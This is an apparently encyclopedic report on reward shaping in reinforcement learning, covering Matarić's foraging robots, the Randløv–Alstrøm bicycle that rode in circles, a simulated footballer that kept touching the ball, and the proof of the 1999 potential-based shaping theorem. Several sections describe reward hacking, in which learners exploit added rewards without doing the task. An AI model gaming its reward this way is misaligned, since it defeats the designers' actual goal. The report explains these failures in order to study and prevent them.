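# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning and its unintended side effects, from the 1990s to language model training

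## What reward shaping is and where it came from

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to the reward that defines a task, so that a system learns the task faster or performs it in a preferred way. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Robot builders took it up in the early 1990s because a robot rewarded only for finishing its task may rarely receive a reward. Engineers have since applied it to simulated bicycles, game-playing programs and large language models. Added rewards speed up learning by changing which actions are rewarded, but this can also change the behaviour the system ends up learning.

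### Learning from reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described the field's task in 1992 as that of "an autonomous learning agent interacting with its world to achieve a goal". For example, suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor of six cells, with a charger in the last cell. The cell the robot occupies is the *state*. In each state the robot has two *actions*, a step left or a step right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it was. Entering the charger's cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

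A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. "Always step right" is one policy, and "toss a coin" is another. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step after the first. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the third by 0.81. The charger is five steps away, so "always step right" has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A robot that wastes ten extra steps on the way gets about 0.23. The robot has to find the policy with the highest expected return, and it starts without a map and without knowing that there is a charger.

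The reward in the corridor is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. Until the robot first reaches the charger by chance, nothing in its experience favours one action over another. A robot that picks each move by coin toss needs 30 steps on average to reach the charger from the far end. If the charger were 100 steps away instead of five, the average would be about 10,000.

Learning is still slow after the agent first reaches the charger. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. In its simplest form, the first visit to the charger raises the estimate only for the last step before it, and the increase then spreads back about one cell per episode. Working out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit for a late reward is called the temporal credit assignment problem. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping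 in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) considered it perhaps the biggest challenge the method faces. The problem is harder in real tasks, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them, and both the effects of actions and the rewards may be random.

### Adding a reward, and what can go wrong

A designer who knows where the charger is can use that knowledge to guide the robot. The reward that defines the task is the *base reward*, R. The designer adds a *shaping term*, F, which rewards the robot for something that usually goes along with success, and trains it on R + F. In the corridor, F might be a small reward for each step to the right, so the robot now learns something from its first step.

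Whether the robot learns the right thing depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose F gives 0.1 for each step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. A robot in the cell next to the charger can step in and collect 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, or it can step back and forth forever, collecting 0.1 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 0.47. Stepping in is better, so the bonus does no harm. If the bonus is 0.3, however, stepping in yields 1.3 and moving back and forth yields 1.42. The best policy for R + F is then to walk to the cell next to the charger and step back and forth forever, which yields a base reward of zero. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 0.27, a threshold that isn't obvious from looking at the corridor.

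With any shaping term F, we need to know whether the policy that is best for R + F is also best for R. A 1999 theorem guarantees this for one family of terms, called potential-based shaping. Most terms used in practice have no such guarantee, and the answer depends on the sizes of the rewards, the discount factor and the layout of the task, as in the corridor.

A fault in the base reward can produce behaviour that looks much the same. Suppose the designer adds no shaping term, but the robot registers its arrival through a contact sensor that also closes when the robot bumps into the far wall. A robot that learns to bump the wall earns the full base reward, because the designer has misstated the task. Researchers call both cases *reward hacking*, since in both the system earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend, but the remedies differ. Removing the shaping term F stops the shuttling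 but not the wall-bumping. In principle, the base reward R is at fault if the unwanted behaviour would still earn the most reward without F. This test requires a clear separation between R and F, which some designers never made.

### The word and its two meanings

The word "shaping" comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. In the experiment that made him famous, an animal in a box learns to press a lever for food. In Laud's retelling, it is quicker to feed the animal when it approaches the lever than to wait for it to hit the lever by accident. Each part of the behaviour is then soon followed by its own reward.

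In Skinner's procedure, the trainer keeps raising the standard, a step often missing from the computational version. Once the animal approaches the lever reliably, approaching no longer earns food, and it has to touch the lever, then press it. An ordinary shaping term, by contrast, stays in force throughout training, so the corridor robot can keep relying on its rewards for stepping right.

Machine learning took two ideas from Skinner, both called shaping. In the first, the trainer starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder in stages. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto used this method in *Shaping as a Method for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (1992) to teach a simulated robot hand to press keys. In the second, the trainer keeps the task the same and adds rewards. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, defined this kind of shaping as "a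 positive or negative artificial increment to the native task rewards". This report uses the second meaning. Added rewards carry a particular risk because the robot may never train on the task's original reward alone, whereas a robot that practises on easier versions still finishes its training on the real task.

### Robots with a trainer

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, working in Milan, turned Skinner's trainer into software. In *Robot Shaping* (1994), they used reinforcement learning to "shape" both simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour chosen in advance. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Cosma Shalizi's 1999 review of the book that grew out of this work, explains how the system worked. Each robot ran on a classifier system, a collection of if-then rules. Every rule had a strength, and when rules conflicted, the stronger one usually won. A separate "reinforcement program"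 monitored the robot and constantly delivered rewards and punishments. Each reward strengthened the rules behind the latest action, and those rules passed part of the gain back to the rules that had triggered them.

The tasks were modest: follow a light, run for shelter at a loud noise, gather "food" and bring it home. Dorigo and Colombetti trained the compound tasks in parts. One module learned to chase lights, another learned to hide from noise, and then a coordinator learned to give hiding priority. This was also partly shaping in the staged sense, since the coordinator's training could wait until the other modules had finished learning. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reported that a small physical robot learned to approach a light under various conditions of noise and damage, and that guidance from the trainer reduced the number of cycles it needed.

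The approach was attractive because the trainer had to supply so little. As *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper in the same line, points out, the robot needs only a single number that rates its behaviour, which is much easier to produce than a correct answer at every step. The credit assignment problem led Dorigo and Colombetti to avoid rewards that came only at the end. Shalizi regretted this a little, because he would have preferred a program that judged the robot's behaviour as a whole to one handing out nudges that "may or may not end up moving it in the right direction". He also thought the hard part of the design was the coordinators, where the designer has to make sure that purely local decisions about what to reward produce the right behaviour overall.

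In these experiments, all of the robots' reward came from the trainer. The designers had a target behaviour in mind and could recognise it when they saw it, but there was no separate reward function R that defined the task. If the trainer's rewards had taught a robot the wrong behaviour, nobody could have told whether the fault lay in a shaping term or in the statement of the task.

### Matarić's foraging robots

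Maja Matarić's doctoral work at MIT comes closer to the modern form. In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) had up to four wheeled robots with grippers collect pucks and carry them to a home region, in a space so small that they constantly got in each other's way. She greatly simplified the learning problem before designing the reward. Each robot learned only which of four ready-made behaviours (wandering, homing, dispersing, resting) to run in each of sixteen conditions, not how to steer or grip. Four yes-or-no facts defined the conditions: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether it was near another robot, and whether it was night by its internal clock. Everything it learned fitted into a table of 64 numbers, one for each pairing of condition and behaviour.

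Even so, she argued that rewarding a robot only for delivering a puck would not be enough. Learning from delayed reward took hundreds of thousands of trials on problems with up to ten binary features, far more than a physical robot can run. The reward could also reinforce the wrong behaviour. A robot carrying a puck might accidentally enter the home region while avoiding an obstacle, collect the reward, and become more likely to avoid obstacles when carrying pucks. The order of a robot's past behaviours gave little indication of which one had earned the reward, because the outcome of each action also depended on what neighbouring robots were doing. And a robot had no reason to stop a useless behaviour, since any behaviour might eventually lead to a reward.

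Her answer had two parts. The first was to reward subgoals. A robot gained for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for being at home when night ended, and lost for dropping a puck elsewhere or waking up elsewhere. The second was the *progress estimator*, a function that pays or charges a robot while a behaviour is still running. In a short later summary, Matarić (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, described these functions as giving reinforcement "based on immediate measurable progress relative to specific goals". She used two:

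- The homing estimator switched on when a robot grasped a puck. It paid the robot for getting nearer to home, charged it for getting farther away, and gave nothing if the distance stayed the same.
- The interference estimator switched on when another robot was close. It paid for increasing the distance and charged for failing to.

The estimators also acted as a timer. If a behaviour made no progress for a set period, the robot dropped it and tried another.

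The robot used a simple learning rule. It kept a table of the total reward it had received for each pair of condition and behaviour. In each condition, it tried every behaviour at least once, then ran the one with the highest total. Matarić compared three schemes, with twenty fifteen-minute trials for each. She scored each robot by how much of its table matched a policy she had worked out by hand and tested against alternatives.

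| Reward | Learning rule | Drops behaviours that make no progress | Share of the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck at home | Q-learning | No | At most 1/3 |
| Five events, including delivery | Running sum | No | At least 1/2 |
| The same events and two progress estimators | Running sum | Yes | At least 2/3 |

The pattern within the tables supports Matarić's explanation. Conditions for carrying a puck, which used the homing estimator, settled quickly, even though radio delays often made the robots' position data wrong. Conditions for searching for pucks had no estimator and took longer. In the one finished table that Matarić printed for the third scheme, the top-ranked behaviour matches her policy in fifteen of the sixteen conditions. The exception is when a robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home and close to another robot. Her policy sends it home, but the learned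 table scores wandering at 100 and homing at 95.

The comparison is a weaker measure of the added rewards' effect than it looks. The second scheme changed the learning rule as well as the reward, so some of the gap between it and the first may be due to Q-learning. Matarić gave a reason to expect this, arguing that discounting could not help in a setting where sequences of behaviour had no useful order. The comparison between the second and third schemes is cleaner, but the third introduced the timer together with the estimators' rewards, and Matarić attributed part of the improvement to the estimators encouraging exploration. The score also counts agreement with a hand-made policy, when the number of pucks brought home might have been a better measure.

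*Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999) describes a later experiment in which a foraging team learned by Q-learning in every case, but under three different kinds of reward. One was based on each robot's own performance, one on the whole team's performance, and one was a heuristic "shaped reinforcement" that depended on the robot's action and situation. The shaped and individual rewards gave statistically similar results, and both did better than the team reward. At least in that set-up, Q-learning could do well without the heuristic reward, provided that each robot's reward reflected its own work. This suggests that Matarić's first scheme made the unshaped alternative look worse than it had to, though it doesn't refute her, because her robots had fifteen minutes in a crowded pen.

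Matarić's results show one mild side effect. When a robot without a puck met another robot, the interference estimator rewarded any behaviour that moved it away. Wandering and homing therefore often received as much reward as dispersing, and the ranking of the three kept shifting. Matarić judged the alternatives equally effective and accepted the result. She also wrote that a reward function implicitly encodes the designer's knowledge, which is usually added ad hoc, and so biases what the robot can learn. She thought the bias was worth having because her robots learned so little without it.

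Researchers still use progress estimators. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write functions that measure progress, and reported state-of-the-art results on a benchmark of simulated two-handed manipulation with a twentieth of the reward-function samples that the best earlier method needed. Much of the danger in such a function comes from leaving out a penalty for moving away from the goal. Matarić's homing estimator included one, so a robot that shuttled back and forth with its puck lost reward on every retreat. The trick from the corridor would have gained it little or nothing unless the reward for approaching was larger than the penalty. Four years after Matarić's work, the designers of a simulated bicycle rewarded progress towards the goal but left out the penalty.

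## The circling bicycle and the footballer that kept touching the ball

The bicycle was a computer simulation at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program first to keep the bicycle upright, and then to ride it to a distant goal without falling over. For the second task they added a reward for riding towards the goal, and the program rode in circles. A simulated footballer from the same period, with an added reward for touching the ball, reportedly stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly. Both stories became standard warnings about reward shaping, though the evidence for the bicycle is much better.

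### Learning to stay upright

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing task. At every time step the program received five numbers: the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars, and the speed at which they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift the centre of mass to one side. Cyclists also shift their weight at speed, often taking a bend by leaning into it and hardly turning the handlebars. The model had a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder to balance.

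The program's only reward was a punishment for falling over. This base reward was enough without any shaping because a beginner falls all the time. The longest ride in its first 151 attempts was 7 metres, so the program soon learned something from every attempt, whereas the robot in the corridor might wander for a long while before its first reward.

A fall may follow several turns of the handlebars, some of which caused it and some of which delayed it. Randløv and Alstrøm's answer to this credit assignment problem was a learning method called Sarsa(λ), which spreads the blame over recent actions. Like Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows action a in state s. The name comes from the five things it uses for each correction: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. After each step it computes an error:

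δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The error is positive if the step went better than the estimate and negative if it went worse. The simplest version of Sarsa corrects only the estimate for the latest action. Sarsa(λ) also corrects the estimates for earlier actions, each in proportion to a *trace*, a number that rises when the program takes the action and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. Randløv and Alstrøm used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a trace shrinks to about 54% of its value after ten steps and to under 5% after fifty. A fall therefore mostly lowers the estimates for the last few dozen actions.

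Randløv and Alstrøm counted the task as learned once the program had kept the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv averaged the learning curves of 40 programs and put the mean learning time at about 500 falls. Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, wrote that the pair's program needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line.

### Why riding in circles earned a reward

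The goal in the second task was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2024). A reward given only on arrival would be far too sparse for a program that can barely balance, and discounting would also shrink it. Even if the journey took only 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would make the reward worth about 0.00004 of its full value when counted from the start.

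Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the program for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they didn't punish it for riding away. They reported that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

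Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the program earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer and loses nothing for getting farther away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap, earning 40 points, and keeps them on the half that leads away. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it earns 100 points a lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, and then the episode is over. If we ignore discounting and any reward for arriving, the circling program matches that total after 25 laps of the small circle or 10 of the large one, having ridden about 3.1 kilometres in either case and returned to where it started.

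Circling produces a net reward only because there is no penalty for riding away from the goal. With a penalty of 1 point per metre for riding away, like the one in Matarić's homing estimator, the points lost in the second half of each lap would cancel those gained in the first.

However, circling around the start was probably not the best policy even for the faulty reward. With these numbers, a circling program earns 1 point for every 3.1 metres it rides, while one that heads straight for the goal earns 1 point per metre. It would do better to ride most of the way first and start circling near the goal. The program seems to have settled on a policy that earned a reasonable reward and was easy to find. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, suggests that turning towards the goal may be risky, because a program collecting a steady reward from a stable circle could lose it by falling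 while it tries to straighten out. In Parr's version the added reward is for balance instead of progress, but his explanation fits the original as well.

This makes any shaping term harder to test. Knowing which policy is best for R + F isn't enough to predict what the program will learn, because learning may stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

### How the bicycle got to the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm did get their bicycle to the goal. Weyrer and colleagues describe the system as using two neural networks, one to balance and one to steer towards the target. Dorigo and Colombetti similarly trained separate modules for separate skills. The bicycle system is an example of shaping in the sense of training in stages as much as in the sense of adding rewards.

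About twenty years later, Le and Chung, and then Le and colleagues, used largely the same bicycle model to train a single agent to ride to a target without falling. Weyrer and colleagues conclude that newer learning algorithms make shaping unnecessary for this task. By "shaping" they seem to mean dividing the work between two networks. On that reading, the later results show that one agent can learn to balance and steer together, but not whether it could do so with a reward for arrival alone.

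Weyrer and colleagues then trained an agent on a more realistic bicycle, which it learned to steer along slaloms, lane changes and full circles at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second. They used curriculum learning, the modern name for starting with easier versions of a task.

Cook designed a network of two neurons by hand, without any training, as Weyrer and colleagues describe. The first neuron compares the bicycle's heading with the desired one and sets an angle of lean. The second turns that angle into a force on the handlebars. Since a controller this small can ride to a goal, at least at sufficient speed, the hard part for Randløv and Alstrøm's program was discovering one from rewards. Randløv had considered it a great advantage of reinforcement learning that the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, without knowing the right action. The circles show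 that a trainer can get even this wrong, because being closer to the goal than a moment ago sounds like a good state.

### The arithmetic of a bonus that can be collected repeatedly

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the right end. Each step between neighbouring states, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100, with no discounting. The best policy from the left end is to walk straight to the goal, for a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

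Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right between neighbouring states. A step right now gives −1 + 3 = +2, and a step left still gives −1. A step right followed by a step left therefore gives a total of +1 and leaves the learner where it started. In the original task, the same round trip gives −2.

| Behaviour, from the left-hand end | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
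|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 97 | 106 |
| 10 round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 |
| 1,000 round trips, then the goal | −1,903 | 1,106 |
| 1,000 round trips, never the goal | −2,000 | 1,000 |

With the bonus, each extra round trip adds 1 to the return, so the learner always gains by continuing. Its return from shuttling has no upper limit and eventually exceeds that of any route that ends at the goal. A larger reward at the goal wouldn't help. Even if that reward were 1 million, a learner with unlimited time could get a higher return by shuttling, though it would take longer.

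As in the corridor, a smaller bonus would help. If each step carries a penalty of c and the bonus is b, a round trip earns b − 2c. With c = 1, round trips lose reward for any bonus below 2, and the learner does best by going to the goal. A bonus of 1.5 would still give it a hint about direction at every step, because a step forward would earn 0.5 and a step back would lose 1.

Discounting helps too, since it puts a limit on what endless shuttling is worth. From the last state before the goal, a learner that steps back, steps forward and repeats this for ever earns

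(−1 + 2γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99 this comes to about 49, less than the 100 earned by stepping into the goal, so the bonus of 3 does no harm. With γ = 0.999 it comes to about 499, and the learner earns more by staying out of the goal. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.995. A designer could test the bonus at 0.99, find no problem, and later change the best policy by raising the discount factor without changing any reward.

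If the designer also deducts 3 for each step back, a round trip no longer earns a net bonus. Klassen does this with a potential function, which is also the basis of the 1999 theorem.

### The footballer

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proved that theorem, also includes the football story. The story came from David Andre and Astro Teller, who had bred teams of simulated footballers. A player received a reward for touching the ball, presumably because it had to reach the ball to do anything useful with it. It learned to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. In Parr's retelling, the accumulated reward for touches outweighed the reward for scoring, and the player never tried to score.

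Very small rewards can have this effect if a player can collect them quickly. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and takes 30 seconds to score, and a player beside the ball can touch it five times a second. If each touch earns 0.01 points, the player can make 150 touches in those 30 seconds and earn 1.5 points, which is more than it would get for a goal.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, described the team they entered in RoboCup-98, a competition for football-playing programs and robots. They used genetic programming rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. This method keeps a population of programs, scores each one's fitness, and makes new programs by recombining and altering existing ones, drawing more on those with higher fitness. Each team had eleven players, and every tenth of a second each player's program chose whether to turn, run or kick. The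 fitness score served as the reward, and the designers faced the familiar problem that a random team hardly ever scores a goal. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller called scoring even once "a needle in a haystack search problem".

They answered it with a ranked list of scores. Lower scores were better in their system, but the table lists each item as a benefit.

| What improved a player's score | Largest effect on the score |
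|---|---|
| Getting nearer to the ball than at the start | 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball when it was within reach | 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball in the opponents' half | 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 1 |
| Goals by the team | 1 per goal, up to 10 |
| Winning instead of losing | 30 |

As in the story, Andre and Teller rewarded players for approaching and kicking the ball. But under these rules a vibrating player would have gained almost nothing. All the kicks in a match could improve its score by at most a hundredth of a point, while one goal was worth a full point. A kick counted only if the player then saw the ball roll at least a minimum distance, just out of kicking range, so a light touch wouldn't count. The score for approaching the ball depended on how near the player came and didn't accumulate over repeated approaches.

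The paper doesn't mention a player that vibrated. The rule about rolling looks like a remedy for one, but Andre and Teller don't say they added it for that reason, and the player could have come from an earlier version of the scoring or from another experiment. The paper makes the story plausible but doesn't confirm it. By contrast, the researchers who ran the bicycle experiment reported the circles in their own publication and gave the radius.

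The finished team played something like real football. It won one match, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams placed above it. It drew with the winner of its group by using an offside trap, which had evolved in practice matches against the 1997 champions. Andre and Teller wrote that once a team had learned to score against an opponent, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect on its fitness. They also trained the teams in stages, first on an empty field, then against opponents that stood still and kicked, then against the champions, and finally against other successful teams from the same population. A team that spent its time touching the ball would have failed the first stage, which required a goal within 30 seconds. The effect of the ranked scores can't be separated from that of the staged opponents in these results, and the teams also started with simple hand-written routines for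 running to the ball and kicking it.

### Two ways to stop the repetition

Without the added rewards, a bicycle that circles forever and a footballer that only touches the ball would earn nothing, because the first never reaches the goal and the second never scores. The fault in both cases is therefore in the shaping term F, not in the base reward R. The designers rewarded something that a competent performer does on the way to success, and the learner found a way to repeat it without succeeding.

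But the two added rewards need different repairs. The bicycle rider was rewarded for a change of position, moving closer to the goal, and it has to move away before it can approach again. A designer can therefore subtract exactly as much reward when the rider moves away as it gained by approaching. The designer doesn't need to know how large the circles will be or how long the rider will keep circling.

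A player can collect the reward for touching the ball repeatedly because nothing has to be undone between touches. The designer could penalize the player for losing the ball, but a player that vibrates beside the ball may never lose it. Andre and Teller instead capped the total reward a player could get from kicking and set the cap far below the value of a goal. This works if the cap is small enough relative to a goal. A cap of 0.01 leaves a wide margin when a goal is worth 1, but with a cap of 2, a player that only kicked the ball could have collected more reward than one that kicked it rarely and scored once, at least before the match result was counted.

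How the tasks end also matters. Reaching the goal ends both the bicycle's ride and any further reward for progress, so the faulty reward favors delaying arrival. A football match continues after a goal, and the player can go back to touching the ball. To score, the player gives up only the touches it could have made in the meantime, so whether it scores depends on how fast it can collect each kind of reward.

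## The 1999 theorem on which added rewards are safe

The simulated bicycle would have gained no reward by circling if it had lost as much for riding away from the goal as it gained for riding towards it. This fix is one case of a general rule that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, in the same paper as the footballer story. In what they called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number, its *potential*, and rewards the learner for the change in potential at each step. They proved that adding this kind of reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every task, whatever numbers the designer chooses. They also proved that any other form of added reward changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

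### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to *Markov decision processes*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. Such a process consists of states, actions, a discount factor γ, a base reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and the probability of each such move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the shaping term

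F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are then optimal for R and R + F. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities or the best policy for this to hold.

The theorem requires that Φ depend only on the state and stay the same throughout training, and that the shaping term use the same γ as the return. If γ is below 1, the potentials must also be bounded, which they always are when the number of states is finite. If γ = 1, Klassen also requires that the task have a final state in which rewards stop, and that every policy reach that state with probability 1. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state matters too.

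The γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, while the learner discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9. A learner that gains 3 points on one step and loses 3 on the next is then ahead by 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 points, even though Φ is back where it started. The theorem doesn't cover this added reward.

### The proof

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return of a learner that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in every state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

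Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s)

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again. The part taken away can move inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

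Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The two potentials next to R are the shaping term F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. With γ = 1, the final state needs separate treatment. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The action that was best before is still best, which proves the theorem in both directions.

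Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, not just the optimal one. With potential-based shaping, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the base reward. If it falls 5 points short of the best possible return under R + F, it also falls 5 points short under R. This matters because learning often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, as it apparently did with the bicycle.

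Another proof follows the rewards along a single route. Suppose the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping adds the same total to every policy's return, and the base reward alone determines which policy is best.

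The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on its starting and finishing heights, not on the path between them. The shaping total likewise depends only on where the route starts and ends and, because of discounting, on its length. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the comparison in detail.

### The row of four states again

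In Klassen's row of four states, each step loses 1 point and the step into the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for steps to the right let an agent gain points endlessly by moving back and forth. Klassen's fix gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. There is no discounting, so the shaping term is the difference between two potentials.

A step to the right still earns −1 + 3 = +2, but a step to the left now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore earns −2 in total, the same as before shaping. The step into the goal earns 100, because the potential doesn't change on that step.

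| Behaviour, from the left-hand end | Base reward only | With a bonus of 3 for steps right | With potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 1,000 round trips, then the goal | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |
| 1,000 round trips, never the goal | −2,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

With potentials, every route from the left-hand end to the goal gains exactly 9 points, the difference in potential between the two ends, so the direct route is still the best. The learner gets the same encouragement for each step to the right as it did from the faulty bonus. From the second state, a step right is worth 98 in the base task and a step left 96, if the learner acts optimally afterwards. The potentials raise both values by 6, to 104 and 102, so stepping right is still better by 2.

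This row breaks one of the conditions for γ = 1, because a policy that shuttles back and forth forever never reaches the goal. The conclusion still holds here because such a policy loses 2 points on every round trip, with or without the potentials.

The footballer's reward for touching the ball can't take this form. If the player touches the ball and returns to the same state, its potential hasn't changed, so without discounting it earns nothing overall. A designer could instead base the potential on how near the player is to the ball. The player would then gain reward for approaching the ball and lose the same amount for moving back, so it would earn nothing overall for vibrating beside the ball.

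### What a loop can earn

Potential-based shaping is often explained by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward, which holds in general only without discounting. With γ below 1, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in state s has a discounted shaping total of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). This total is zero if the potential Φ(s) is zero and otherwise has the opposite sign to Φ(s), so a loop from a state with negative potential earns a positive shaping reward.

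Negative potentials are common because designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. A learner 10 steps from the goal then has a potential of −10. With γ = 0.99, it earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points of shaping reward for each step it stays where it is. This seems to repeat the mistake in the bicycle example, since the learner receives a reward for making no progress.

But a learner that makes progress earns the same total. Standing still forever earns 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. A learner that walks straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, earns 1.09 points on its first step, slightly less on each later one, and 1.00 on its last. The discounted sum of those ten rewards is also 10. Standing still earns a little now but delays the larger rewards for walking to the goal, and the delay reduces their discounted value by exactly the amount gained.

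Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, wrote that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. This holds only if we also count what the cycle postpones. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, made the correction explicit, noting that steps around a cycle can carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. A positive shaping reward on a loop in a training run therefore isn't by itself a sign of a mistake.

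### Added rewards of any other form

People more often misquote the other half of the theorem, which is about necessity. In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell wrote that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. They set aside multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which is always harmless but adds nothing. More exactly, any shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and base reward.

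A shaping term that isn't potential-based can change which choice is best, because two routes from the same state can have different shaping totals. Suppose the learner can choose between route A, which collects 5 points of shaping reward, and route B, which collects 3. Suppose also that the base reward pays 1 point for route B and nothing for route A. Route B is best under the base reward alone, but with the shaping term added, A yields 5 points and B only 4. With a potential-based term, every endless route from the same state has the same shaping total. Jenner and colleagues also proved the converse, that a term must be potential-based if all such routes have the same total.

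A term that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a given task. The bonus of 3 for steps to the right, for instance, does no harm if the penalty for each step is 2 points instead of 1. The necessity result guarantees that there is some base reward for which this bonus does harm, but the designer has to find out by calculation or experiment whether their own task has such a reward. Bahrpeyma makes the same point against those who read the theorem as requiring all useful shaping to be potential-based.

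The 1999 proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the task works, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they know that a learner in a grid world, which moves between neighbouring squares, can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that in many cases such knowledge doesn't make any more shaping terms safe. Their result holds as long as, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to each of them. If the designer knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are, potential-based terms are still the only ones safe for every base reward.

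A designer who knows the base reward has more freedom in choosing added rewards, as the step cost example shows. Safety under the theorem is a stronger property than being harmless in one task, and designers can have good reasons to accept the weaker property. But they must then repeat the analysis whenever a reward or the discount factor changes.

### How to choose the potentials

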